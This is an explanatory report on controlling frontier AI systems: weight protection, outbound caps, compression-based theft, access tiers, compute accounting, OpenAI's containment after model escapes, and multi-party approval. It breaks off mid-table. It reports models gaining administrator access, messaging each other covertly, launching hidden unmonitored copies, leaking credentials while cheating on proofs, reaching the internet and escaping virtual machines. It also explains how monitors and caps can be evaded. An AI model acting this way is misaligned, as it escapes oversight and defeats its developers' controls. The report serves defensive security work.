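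An employee who copies the encrypted files from a disk cannot use them without the key. A model that has gained administrator rights on the host still cannot read its own weights. If the model or an accomplice copied the encrypted weights to another of the developer's clusters, the computer in step 4 would not release the key unless that cluster was also running approved software. Attestation is therefore one of the few measures here that can hinder an unauthorised internal deployment.

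But attestation shows only which software is running, not whether that software is any good or whether the person using it has honest intentions. An executive's harmful request, sent through approved code on an approved chip, would pass every check. Somebody also has to decide which software to approve and who holds the keys. Gekker and colleagues note that the hardware vendor manages keys by default in current systems, and that developers should decide early who else might do it. Attestation reports could in principle also go to an outside party.

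Parts of this design are already commercially available. Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and Amazon's cloud division all offer some form of confidential computing, and Gekker and colleagues describe projects by Microsoft with OpenAI, and by Amazon with Anthropic, to use it for serving models. Air gaps, shielded rooms and paired encryption devices are established government practice, but nobody has published an example of a frontier developer combining them with weight enclaves.

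Today's accelerators don't yet meet the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the host's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, whereas SL5 requires the accelerator to control both. Vendors also don't promise protection against physical attacks, and current products can't stop an attacker from leaking data by combining approved operations that are harmless individually. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, addresses some of these problems by not trusting the main processor and by checking that tasks run in an approved order. The alternative is to allow only large, fixed blocks of operations that the developer has already verified.

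The software around the chips is also immature. Gekker and colleagues describe a substantial gap between demonstrations of confidential computing and systems in daily use. Manufacturers' attestation reports have no common format, and staff struggle to investigate faults in a system they can't look into. Most projects also protect only inference, even though a training run produces intermediate copies of the weights that may represent months of computing. In September 2026 the security company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that ties weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

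Gekker and colleagues propose a more radical replacement, the secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computation itself. It would have no operating system and permit only a few operations. Existing protected processors depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. A simpler device would have fewer such flaws, and engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it has certain properties. But it would need roughly the power of a full AI accelerator, which is far harder to seal than the small cryptographic devices that banks use. Leading firms estimate that just making the device tamper-resistant against states would take between 18 months and four years of development, and the complete module is probably several years away.

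Chip designers have to include such features before they finalise a design. A developer that decides in 2028 that it needs SL5 accelerators will be choosing from chips designed years earlier.

### Limiting how much data can leave

An outbound limit relies on a frontier model's weights being far larger than the text it produces. Thiergart and colleagues require hardware on the edge of each enclave that caps the rate at which data can leave, whatever the data contains. The hardware doesn't have to detect an attack, so the cap still holds if every monitor has failed.

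If S is the size of the weights in bytes, r the cap in bytes per second and k the factor by which a thief compresses the weights, the theft takes at least

T = S / (k × r).

The SL5 draft leaves the cap to be set according to the size of the model and the expected attacker. For a model of one terabyte (10¹² bytes) and a cap of 100 kilobytes a second, T without compression is 10¹² / 10⁵ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Developers routinely compress models fourfold to run them more cheaply, and a thief who did the same would need about 29 days. Both figures assume that the thief can use the whole connection. In practice, the thief would have to share it with the company's normal traffic or crowd that traffic out, which staff would notice.

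The cap on outbound data doesn't stop an employee with physical access to the machine from copying the weights onto a drive. At a gigabyte a second, a fast drive can copy one terabyte in about 17 minutes. The design also gives developers a legitimate reason to carry drives, because they have to use encrypted physical media for any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the cap. Guarded doors and the rule that two people authorise operations on the weights have to prevent this kind of copying.

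The cap of 100 kilobytes a second blocks theft of the weights over the network but barely limits misuse by authorised users. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so the connection can carry roughly 25,000 tokens a second, enough for 500 agents each writing 50 tokens a second day and night. A single agent uses only 200 bytes a second, so a cap low enough to hinder one person's misuse would first halt the rest of the company's work.

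In theory, the cap does restrict misuse on a very large scale. A million agents writing at that speed would produce 200 megabytes of text a second, 2,000 times the cap. But whoever runs them doesn't need to read everything they write, because the agents could work inside the enclave and send out only their conclusions.

Thiergart and colleagues recommend that legitimate work send out less data, which allows a lower cap. A developer can remove the model's written reasoning from its answers, combine results before sending them, or send out a short plan for a weaker model to carry out in the outer zone. Removing the reasoning complicates oversight, because any monitor that reads it would have to run inside the enclave as signed code.

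The method depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs. Thiergart and colleagues say that a developer needs other controls where they aren't, as with small models and models that produce video. An hour of video can be larger than a year of one person's text. Ordinary software on the boundary may also contain flaws that let data bypass the cap. Gekker and colleagues therefore suggest formal verification, a mathematical proof that a network device cannot send more than a set amount under any conditions. Such proofs used to require too much expert labour for most companies, but Gekker and colleagues expect AI coding tools to make them cheaper.

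A cap does little against distillation, because someone copying the model needs only its answers. At 25,000 tokens a second, the example connection could carry about 2.2 billion tokens a day, plenty of training material. Gekker and colleagues call leakage through answers an open problem even for the secure weight module.

### How much compression helps a thief

Fourfold compression is normal when the compressed model has to run quickly. A thief doesn't need it to run quickly, so they can compress the weights much further, get them out and repair the damage afterwards with additional training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could compress weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of ability, cutting the time for a theft from months to days.

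In one threat model, an attacker has already broken into a server that runs the model for the public and can read the unencrypted weights. The attacker has no physical access to the server, so they cannot plug in a drive. Because the defender inspects outgoing traffic, the attacker has to disguise the stolen data as ordinary output, and the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day. If the theft takes T days, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

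Brown and colleagues applied this to a model like GPT-4, at 3.6 terabytes, with p at 0.1 per cent. If the service sends only text, then under their most generous assumptions about the attacker, stealing the uncompressed weights takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years, and succeeds about 0.2 per cent of the time. With 32-fold compression, the theft takes 188 days and succeeds 83 per cent of the time. If each user also receives one image a day, the theft takes 118 days without compression and less than four days with it. The type of output matters more than compression in this example, so developers can benefit from separating the machines that hold a language model's weights from those that produce images and sound.

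The experimental results are less alarming than the headline range of compression figures. The main test used Qwen2-1.5B, an open model roughly a thousand times smaller than a frontier system. It compressed the model's weights from their usual 16 bits each to 1.15, then retrained the model on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of its original training data. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 56.5 per cent to 54.9 per cent. Its ability to predict ordinary text suffered more. Going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about a 14-fold reduction, rather than the 16-fold that Brown and colleagues state.

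A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did worse. When Brown and colleagues compressed it roughly tenfold, to about 1.5 bits per weight, its score on the same exam fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent, though they gave it only a twentieth as much retraining. The upper end of their range comes from Llama-3-70B, which is ten times larger again. Its weights stayed numerically close to the originals when compressed 160-fold, to 0.1 bits each, but the researchers did not fully test what the compressed model could still do. They take this as evidence that larger models are easier to compress. If that holds for frontier models, the danger is greater than their small-scale tests showed, but nobody has published a test on a frontier model.

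A developer choosing a cap has to allow for this possibility. The table below applies the earlier formula to the one-terabyte model. The last two columns give the cap that would make a theft take a year and the number of agents that could work under that cap.

| Compression | Data to move | Time at 100 kilobytes a second | Cap for a one-year theft | Agents under that cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 terabyte | 116 days | 32 kilobytes a second | 158 |
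| 4-fold | 250 gigabytes | 29 days | 8 kilobytes a second | 40 |
| 16-fold | 62.5 gigabytes | 7 days | 2 kilobytes a second | 10 |
| 100-fold | 10 gigabytes | 28 hours | 0.3 kilobytes a second | 1 |

If an attacker could compress the weights 100-fold, a cap low enough to prevent their theft for a year would let the full output of only one agent leave the enclave. A ten-terabyte model would allow ten times as much traffic, so growth in model size helps the defender. Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed upload limits in 2024, suggested that the defender also compress the model's legitimate answers so that a lower cap would suffice.

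The attack also requires conditions that the rest of the SL5 design tries to prevent. The attacker has to read unencrypted weights and run a heavy compression program on the server, which a defender might notice. An enclave that runs only signed code would block the program, and accelerators that decrypt internally would stop the attacker from reading unencrypted weights. Brown and colleagues left hardware protections out of their analysis, so their results apply to a developer whose only remaining defence is the outbound limit. For that developer, a limit of 100 kilobytes a second may delay the theft by a week instead of four months.

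Brown and colleagues also tried three defences that change the weights. One was extra training that makes the weights harder to compress, but it raised the attacker's costs by only 3 to 10 per cent. Another rearranged the weights at regular intervals, without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. They found that a capable attacker could undo much of the rearrangement, which was easy for a single layer of the network but much harder for the whole model at once.

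Brown and colleagues prefer the third defence, a forensic watermark. The developer makes tiny changes to selected weights that together encode a 128-bit message, such as the time and the server where this copy was running. If a stolen copy turns up, investigators can read the message to learn when and where it was taken. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one chip. After they fine-tuned the marked model on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 per cent of the encoded bits had changed, few enough for an error-correcting code to recover the entire message.

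The watermark doesn't prevent theft, though it might deter an employee who knows that a stolen copy can be traced to a particular server and hour. Brown and colleagues did not test it against a thief who tries to remove it. Investigators also can't read the watermark without the stolen weights, which they won't have if the thief keeps the copy on a private server.

### Checking the weights for tampering

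The measures so far mainly protect confidentiality. To protect integrity, a developer can use a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and if the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

The developer computes a hash of the weights when it approves a model, and stores copies in several places controlled by different people. Whenever a machine loads the weights, it computes the hash again and compares it with the stored copies. An employee or a model that alters the weights would also have to alter every stored copy to avoid detection. If there were only one copy, whoever administered the system holding it could change both the weights and the hash undetected.

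Reading a terabyte takes minutes, so a developer can run this check each time it loads the model, but not before each answer. Somebody could change the weights in memory between loads, which is one reason to deny the host access to the accelerator's memory. Thiergart and colleagues apply signatures and start-up checks to the code and firmware in an enclave, but their draft does not describe an equivalent check for the weight files. Hashes also complicate the use of watermarks, because a developer that gives each server's copy its own watermark has to record a separate hash for each copy.

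A matching hash shows only that the weights have not changed since the developer computed it. Suppose an insider slips examples into the training data that give the model a secret loyalty. The company trains the model, tests it, finds nothing wrong and stores its hash in five places. Every later check will confirm that the weights are the ones the company approved, even though they contain the secret loyalty. The checks will also flag a colleague's attempt to remove the loyalty without permission, because changing the weights changes the hash.

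Legitimate training also changes the weights, and a company may produce many versions of a model in a week. To catch earlier tampering, the company needs a record for each version that links its hash to the previous version's hash, the exact data and code that produced the change, and the people who approved it. Investigators cannot tell from this record whether the data was harmful, and the record covers changes to the system prompt only if the company hashes the prompt too.

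The table compares how these measures work against a model that tries to copy itself out, an employee who steals the weights, and an authorized user who uses the model for a harmful purpose.

| Measure | Rogue model | Thieving employee | Authorised misuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped network | Removes the direct route to outside computers | Stops uploads, but not a drive | No effect on someone working inside the network |
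| Enclave with signed code | Keeps the model from running its own code next to the weights, if review is sound | Same, unless the employee can get code signed | No effect, since requests go through approved code |
| Outbound limit | Delays the copy by days or months, depending on compression | Delays theft over the network, but not by drive | Almost no effect |
| Decryption inside the chip, with attestation | Blocks copies on unapproved machines, including the developer's own | Makes copied files useless without the key; current chips are weak against physical attack | No effect on an approved machine |
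| Guarded and shielded rooms | Block radio signals | Main defence against a drive | No effect on someone with access |
| Forensic watermark | Can identify an escaped copy if investigators obtain its weights | Can show when and where the theft happened | No effect |
| Hashes in several places | Reveal changes to approved weights, but not copying | Same | No effect, since the weights stay the same |

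## Limiting what people and models can do with a running system

A developer can keep its weight files perfectly secure and still lose control over their use, because without moving the weights, a model can sabotage research and an executive can plan a takeover. The limits therefore have to apply to the running system.

### Unauthorised internal deployment

An unauthorised internal deployment, meaning one without approval or outside the normal logging, requires only the weights, an account that can start jobs and a few accelerators. A server with eight accelerators, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, can hold a one-terabyte model and leave half a terabyte for the text it is processing. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, that server accounts for less than one in 10,000.

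A model could also start the deployment. For example, an agent that runs experiments for researchers already has permission to submit jobs to the cluster, and it could submit one that loads a second copy of its own model with no monitor attached. That copy could spend weeks looking for a way out of the network, or altering the data that will train the next model, without anyone reading its reasoning. But the agent would still be monitored while it set this up, and it would have to use either its own account's permissions or stolen ones. In the July break-out, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster, which shows that this is realistic.

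A person can usually set up a hidden server more easily than a model can. An engineer who maintains the company's servers can start an extra one for a few colleagues, give it a dull project name, and offer an explanation if somebody asks about it. A senior manager can tell staff to leave it out of the logs. The group would gain answers without a record of its questions, whereas a rogue model would gain unsupervised computing power. The colleagues' logins may reveal their server, but a model's hidden copy may never interact with a person.

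Companies also lose track of models by accident. In July, OpenAI overlooked one saved version when it shut down the others. A model that an administrator or a capable agent is trying to hide will be harder to keep track of.

### Two meanings of least privilege

Least privilege limits which files, credentials, networks and training code a model can reach. It also limits which people can access the model, and whether they get a chat window, a version without refusals or the weights themselves.

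OpenAI tightened the limits on its models after the July break-out. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company removed potentially vulnerable services that its workloads had shared. The package server where the agents left one another messages was this kind of service. The company also cut standing privileges, which are permissions that an account holds all the time rather than for a single task. It added network controls so that a break-in at one workload or service would not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks.

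Credentials need the same treatment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) mentions an internal model that tried to cheat when asked to prove theorems and, in doing so, posted one researcher's access token for GitHub, a code-hosting site, where anyone could read it. Such a token works like a password. The harm from such a leak depends on what the token opens and for how long. A token that opens one folder for an hour is probably useless by the time anyone finds it, but one that never expires and opens everything the researcher can open gives a stranger the researcher's access. A company's own permission system cannot limit keys that outsiders have left on the internet, such as the developers' keys that agents found online in another incident and used to get data from the US Census Bureau.

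Software has to enforce these limits, because a model may not respect a limit that appears only in its instructions. IT Brief UK reported that the long-running model OpenAI paused in July kept probing its surroundings after it hit a restriction, whereas earlier systems had tended to stop.

A simple rule for agents is to give each one only the overlap between what its user may do and what its task needs:

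P(agent) = P(user) ∩ P(task)

If a researcher can open 400 folders and the task needs three of them, the agent gets access to only those three. If the task also needs a folder that the researcher can't open, the agent can't open it either, which removes the confused deputy problem. But nobody can list in advance every file that an open-ended research project will require, so staff will either grant too much access at the start or answer permission requests all day, and then they tend to approve requests without reading them.

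Delaney and colleagues want developers to report the extent of a model's permissions, including whether it can run commands, at what level of privilege, and whether it can raise its own access without a person's help. They also ask what part AI plays in approving training runs, allocating computing power and deciding on releases. They want developers to assess whether any AI models that operate security controls are trustworthy.

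Limiting a model's access to files, networks and credentials does little against a small group that wants a plan for a takeover, because the model can still write the plan without them. Restricting who can use the model can help against such a group, but it doesn't stop the model from misbehaving while an approved person is using it.

### A ladder of access

The table runs from the mildest form of access to the most dangerous.

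| Form of access | What a rogue model could do | What a small group could do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged chat | Mislead the reader or give subtly bad advice | Get ordinary planning help, with refusals in force and every request on record | Personal account, full log, daily quota |
| Agent with tools | Change code, start jobs, send data out | Replace staff who might object | Permissions for each task, log of every action, cap on the number of agents |
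| Helpful-only version | Act without trained refusals | Get help with hacking, weapons or a takeover | Named testers, isolation, end date, quota sized to the test |
| Fine-tuning | Remove safeguards from a copy or shape its successor | Make a private helpful-only model or plant a secret loyalty | Checks on data and code, tests of the result, record of every version |
| Raw weights | Copy itself, or run beyond the reach of filters and logs | The same | Almost no holders, signed code, approval by several people |

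Logged chat gives an employee roughly the same access as a customer. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers report whether their models refuse clearly harmful instructions even from authorised staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement from November 2026, describes filters that block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons and apply equally to employees and the public. A quota on chat use would barely affect honest users. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 20,000 tokens an hour, so a limit of 200,000 tokens a day would not inconvenience anyone who reads the answers. A single agent writing 50 tokens a second would reach that limit in 67 minutes.

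Before a public release, OpenAI's employees move a new model out of the isolated research environment and use it as an agent in their own work, with access to the internet, the company's Slack, its source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. The company tests the model's alignment first, partly by replaying records of past work in Codex, its coding agent. It also expects staff who use Codex to keep Auto-Review switched on, which flags actions that look dangerous and refers them to the user. This is a reasonable check on the model, but it offers no protection when the user wants the dangerous action. A cap on the number of agents per account does more to limit misuse by staff. A researcher may need 20 agents at once, but anyone who asks for 5,000 should have to explain why.

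Helpful-only versions need stronger isolation and a shorter list of users. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could test their full hacking ability. A developer can set a tight quota for a test because it knows roughly how much work the test involves. A set of 2,000 questions with answers of 1,500 tokens each takes three million tokens, so an account that has used 30 million has been doing something else. Access should also end with the test, or the list of people who can use the model without refusals will grow with every project.

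Someone who can copy the raw weights can use the model without any of these limits. A log may record the copying, but not what the person does with the copy. Delaney and colleagues would also count access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. A company may guard these weights less carefully once no product depends on them.

The developer has to work out what each account could reach through everything it can operate, because job titles are a poor guide to where someone stands on the ladder. An employee may officially have access only to an agent with tools, but if one of those tools is a command line on a machine that stores the weights, both the employee and the agent have access to the weights. Delaney and colleagues warn that a series of small changes, such as giving a model one more tool or editing its system prompt, can produce a system much riskier than the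 one the developer assessed, though they don't ask for a new risk report after each change.

### Why fine-tuning is hard to control

A developer can deny most employees access to the weights without disrupting their work, but it can't deny its researchers the ability to fine-tune models, which many of them do every day. Fine-tuning can teach a model to write better code, but it can also remove the model's safeguards, even by accident. Delaney and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to".

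This happens because the error L that fine-tuning reduces counts only the new examples. If these are all programming exercises, nothing in L penalises the loss of a refusal, and the weights that produce refusals can shift along with the rest. A developer can add a second term, so that training reduces

L_task + λ × L_refusal

where L_refusal measures how badly the model does on a fixed set of requests that it ought to refuse, and λ sets how much this counts. The company's fine-tuning service could add the term to every run, which would prevent many accidents. It would not stop a person who controls the training code from setting λ to zero. Some legitimate research needs λ at zero, such as a study of how easily refusals break.

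The service could also test each new version before anyone uses it. If, for example, the original model refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests and the fine-tuned one refuses 61, the service would isolate the new version until somebody had looked at it. Such tests can detect lost refusals, which show up on almost any list of harmful requests. They are much less effective at detecting a secret loyalty, which may stay dormant throughout the tests.

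One option that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give developers in *AI-Enabled Coups* is to let researchers fine-tune models only through a monitored interface. The researcher submits data and settings, the company's system trains the model and keeps the new weights, and the researcher can then query the result. This suits routine work, but researchers inventing new training methods need to change code that the interface hides, and those studying a model's internal workings need to see inside it. Researchers in both groups often work on safety.

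A developer can also require several people to approve a run, but reviewing takes time. If 300 researchers each start four runs a day and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each run, the reviews take 200 hours a day, which is full-time work for 25 people. Agents that run experiments overnight could multiply the number of runs by ten. In practice, a developer would have to require approval only for runs that start from a helpful-only model or aim to produce one, and rely on automatic tests to detect when a supposedly ordinary run has produced one.

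The most drastic option is to ban the training of helpful-only models (models without guardrails), so that insiders have no such model to misuse. Developers would then lose a tool they rely on to measure dangerous abilities. A ban also wouldn't prevent an employee with unrestricted access to fine-tuning from making such a model privately, so it would have to be combined with one of the other measures.

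Fine-tuning by AI agents poses the same problems. An agent that automates research may have good reason to launch training runs, including ones on its own successor. It could propose the data and code while a separate system, which it cannot alter, carries out the run and the tests. This design limits a person in the same way, so it can protect against both threats. The main difference is that a person with enough authority can demand an exemption.

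### Deciding who gets access and counting them

In April 2025 Stix and colleagues found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent, and proposed that every frontier developer write an internal usage policy. The policy would specify who may use each highly capable system and under what conditions. Access tiers would depend on what a person's work requires and possibly on a security clearance. Two new bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, would supervise decisions and enforce the policy through technical monitoring and human review. Before internal use began, the developer would test the model for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend, and document its abilities and safeguards for cleared staff and government agencies.

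They drew partly on industries that handle dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, which commonly restrict access inside the organisation. The comparison works well for theft and accidents. It is less helpful for power grabs, because access to a dangerous pathogen doesn't give a laboratory director a workforce, as access to AI models could.

Delaney and colleagues ask for numbers that would let a regulator see whether such a policy has any effect. Developers would report roughly how many employees and contractors can query the model, how many can fine-tune it, how many can access the weights, and how many can use versions with reduced safeguards. They would also report whether they log all interactions, whether they use software to search the logs for unusual patterns, and whether they limit the rate of use.

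A simple count of the people with access could mislead a regulator. One company might let 60 people use the helpful-only version, all of them testers under full logging, while another lets only five use it, all of them executives with no logging. The second company may be safer against a foreign spy looking for someone to bribe, but it is also much closer to exclusive access. The count is more informative if the developer breaks it down by role and reports how many people at each level work under logging. A count of employees also leaves out the agents that work under their accounts, so one person at the second level of the ladder may account for a thousand active users of the company's systems.

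### Usage logs and compute accounting

A useful log records who made a request, which version of the model answered, what the model wrote and which tools it used. The server has to write the log, because a program that a user or an agent controls can leave things out. Someone also has to read the log, and anyone who reads the records of senior staff's activity has to be someone those staff can't fire.

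AI now does most of the monitoring. In OpenAI's system, small detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimated in August that the monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Before the July break-out, OpenAI mainly monitored the uses it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model had tools.

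Logs can only show activity that passes through the logging system. A hidden deployment avoids it by definition, but it can't avoid using chips. Compute accounting takes advantage of this by requiring every large run to match an approved request, much as a bank requires every withdrawal to match an account. It could work as follows:

1. A person or an agent requests a run, giving the model, the purpose, the number of chips and the expected hours.
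2. Somebody with the authority to do so approves the request, and the system issues a job number.
3. The cluster refuses to start any job without a valid number.
4. Separate meters, which the people running the jobs don't control, record how much each chip has worked.
5. Auditors subtract the approved jobs from the metered total and investigate whatever is left over.

The method is poor at finding small deployments, though it finds large ones well. A cluster of 100,000 chips provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. One hidden eight-chip server uses 5,760 of them, or 0.008 per cent. If the meters and records disagree by 0.1 per cent for innocent reasons, such as failed jobs and maintenance, that is 72,000 chip-hours, enough to hide 12 such servers. If each server can run 100 agents at once, that is 1,200 agents. An auditor who checks only the total would therefore detect a million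 hidden agents but not a thousand. Checking each chip separately would mostly fix this, because a busy chip with no job number stands out in a cluster of any size.

Compute accounting also doesn't show whether the stated purpose is true. A manager could get approval for a large "evaluation" and then use the agents to plan a campaign against a rival. The chip-hours would match the request, so reviewers could detect the deception only by reading the contents of the usage log.

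The closest example in current practice is a central system that OpenAI announced in November 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system tracks every research workload that runs a model, including training, testing and data processing. When a monitor flags a job to be stopped, it sends the job's number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission, finds that it has been withdrawn, and rejects the request, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reported. There can be a delay of up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions to save work. If Control Room fails, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, frontier research jobs get no output. This matters for both threats, because a model or an administrator trying to run something unseen would otherwise start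 by disabling the tracking system.

Control Room is built to stop jobs. Full compute accounting would also check each job against an approved purpose and look for chips running models through other software.

### OpenAI's pause and its new containment

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold. It had concluded on 7 August that Astra, its next major model, might have reached the highest category of hacking ability in its safety framework.

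On 20 September a research model reached the internet again, in a limited way. It was training on a web-search task and should have had only an offline copy to search. It found a gap in the network restrictions and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and according to TechSpot the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI allows staff 30 minutes to rule out a real problem for its most serious alerts.

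OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, as the company acknowledged in a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The model did reach the internet and monitoring detected it, but detection was of limited use without a reliable way to stop the model. An agent writing 50 tokens a second can produce 450,000 tokens in two and a half hours, but only 1,750 in the 35 seconds that Control Room needs.

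OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

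Frontier training now takes place offline, behind several barriers. A sandbox restricts what the model's programs may do, a virtual machine separates them from the underlying computer, and controls at the edge of the network and the cloud service cut the whole cluster off from the internet. After the September incident, OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers so that a single mistake in the settings could no longer let a model out. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and stops the job automatically.

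OpenAI tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break them. In October, it reported that the models had found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. The results suggest that a barrier that looks sound to human engineers may not hold against the next model, so the testing has to continue for as long as the models improve.

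The November statement divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) lists the company's reasons for being strictest at this stage. The models haven't finished their safety training, a training run involves huge numbers of actions that no one reviews individually, and researchers sometimes use far larger teams of agents than customers do. OpenAI's example is the 10,000 agents it combined to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Once employees start using the model in their own work, OpenAI relies on alignment, filters and monitoring instead of isolation.

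In August, OpenAI also began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools that involve models at least as capable as its Sol model. By November, it was monitoring everything its frontier models produced in research and internal use, according to 日本時事新聞.

OpenAI designed these stages mainly around models that misbehave and outsiders who misuse them. An internal Safety Advisory Group can examine the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions. But the filters OpenAI describes for internal use screen for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, which would not cover an executive's request for a plan to sideline parliament.

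## Requiring several people to approve an action

Most limits on a running system still let one person with the right permissions act alone. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended multi-party authorization for every system that a company uses to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. Under this design, two or more authorised parties must approve an action, and nobody has standing access to critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a colleague for it, gives a business reason and gets it for a limited time.

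### What the rule has to specify

A company that requires several people to approve an action also has to decide exactly which action the approval covers, how many approvals that action needs, who may give them, and what prevents the action if they are missing.

Each approval should cover a narrowly defined action, because permission to "access the weights" could allow one copy or a hundred. In RAND's benchmark for SL3, each time someone intentionally copies the full weights, they need a separate approval for a number of copies fixed in advance. An approval could also specify the model's hash, the destination and an expiry time. The company then needs a way to check that the approved model is the one running. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights.

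Companies also have to decide whether the person making the request counts as one of the required people. In the system Anthropic described in May 2025, the requester counts. An employee who needs the weights authenticates with a physical security key, writes a justification and gets authorisation from one other person at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. A stricter company could require approval from two other people.

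Who can approve an action matters as much as how many people must approve it. RAND recommends that the people approving a copy of model weights include a key executive, such as the chief information security officer. This makes it harder for junior staff to arrange a copy among themselves, but it does not restrain the executive. To cover executives too, a rule has to bar anyone who reports to the requester from approving the request.

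Either software or cryptography can enforce the rule. With software, a server collects the approvals and allows the action once it has enough. This works for almost any action, but whoever administers the server may be able to insert a false approval. RAND stresses that nobody should be able to bypass the approval of security-relevant code, whether through a "force submit" button or by opening the files with another tool.

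The company uses cryptography to split a secret key so that no single person holds it. Suppose the key is the number 7. The company picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x. It gives one person the point (1, 11), another (2, 15) and a third (3, 19). Any two of them can combine their points to find the line, and its value at x = 0 is the key. One point alone is consistent with every possible key, so its holder learns nothing about the key. Real systems use the same method with very large numbers, in arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed size. To require three people instead of two, the company uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

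A missing share of a key is harder for an administrator to forge than a missing entry in a database. But splitting a key works only for actions that need one, such as decrypting weights or signing code for an enclave. Combining the shares briefly recreates the whole key, so this has to happen inside protected hardware. RAND's measures for SL5 also rule out any backup way of recovering keys, so if two of the three people above lost their shares, the company would lose the weights that the key protects.

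### The SL5 rule and older precedents

The SL5 draft takes its rule from control AC-3(2), dual authorization, in a catalogue of security controls by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The control requires two authorised people to approve certain commands before they run. Thiergart and colleagues let each developer choose the commands but emphasise operations that involve protected models or their keys. They also require at least one custodian to take part in any operation on the weights. Split keys or approval software can enforce this.

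Custodians are the highest of five levels of staff in the SL5 design. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances, and staff at the higher levels and their references are also interviewed. The company rescreens custodians every 13 months and the lowest level every 18, and it restricts what custodians may do after they leave. Thiergart and colleagues doubt this is enough, because a private company can't investigate people as a government can. This doubt is one of their reasons for wanting a second person involved.

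Requiring two authorised people to be present in a secure room works on the same principle. Only custodians may enter unescorted. Everyone else, including vendors and staff one level below custodians, needs a custodian with them the whole time, and the company logs what they do. This rule makes it hard to plug in a drive unseen. It does less against a harmful typed command, unless the other person understands the work well enough to recognise it.

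Nuclear forces and banks have required several people to approve certain actions for decades. In an American missile launch centre, two officers must act together to launch. This rule applies to the people who carry out the order, but the president can give the order alone. Routine also weakens such rules. In August 2007, several people in turn skipped their checks at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota. Crews then loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber by mistake, and nobody noticed for about 36 hours.

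Banks commonly have one employee enter a large payment and another approve it. In February 2016, thieves broke into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank, sent payment orders worth nearly $1 billion, and got away with $81 million. The approval step did not stop the orders because it checked credentials, and the thieves had stolen valid ones from the bank's operators.

### The arithmetic of collusion

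Suppose that each employee independently has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt, meaning willing to help with a harmful action, and that honest approvers always refuse harmful requests. The probability that both members of a fixed pair are corrupt is then 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

If a corrupt requester may choose among 20 approvers, only one of them has to be corrupt. The probability of that is

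1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

The table compares several arrangements. The middle column shows the results if the requester is corrupt, and the last column accounts for the 1 per cent chance that they are.

| Arrangement | Chance that a corrupt requester gets approval | Overall chance |
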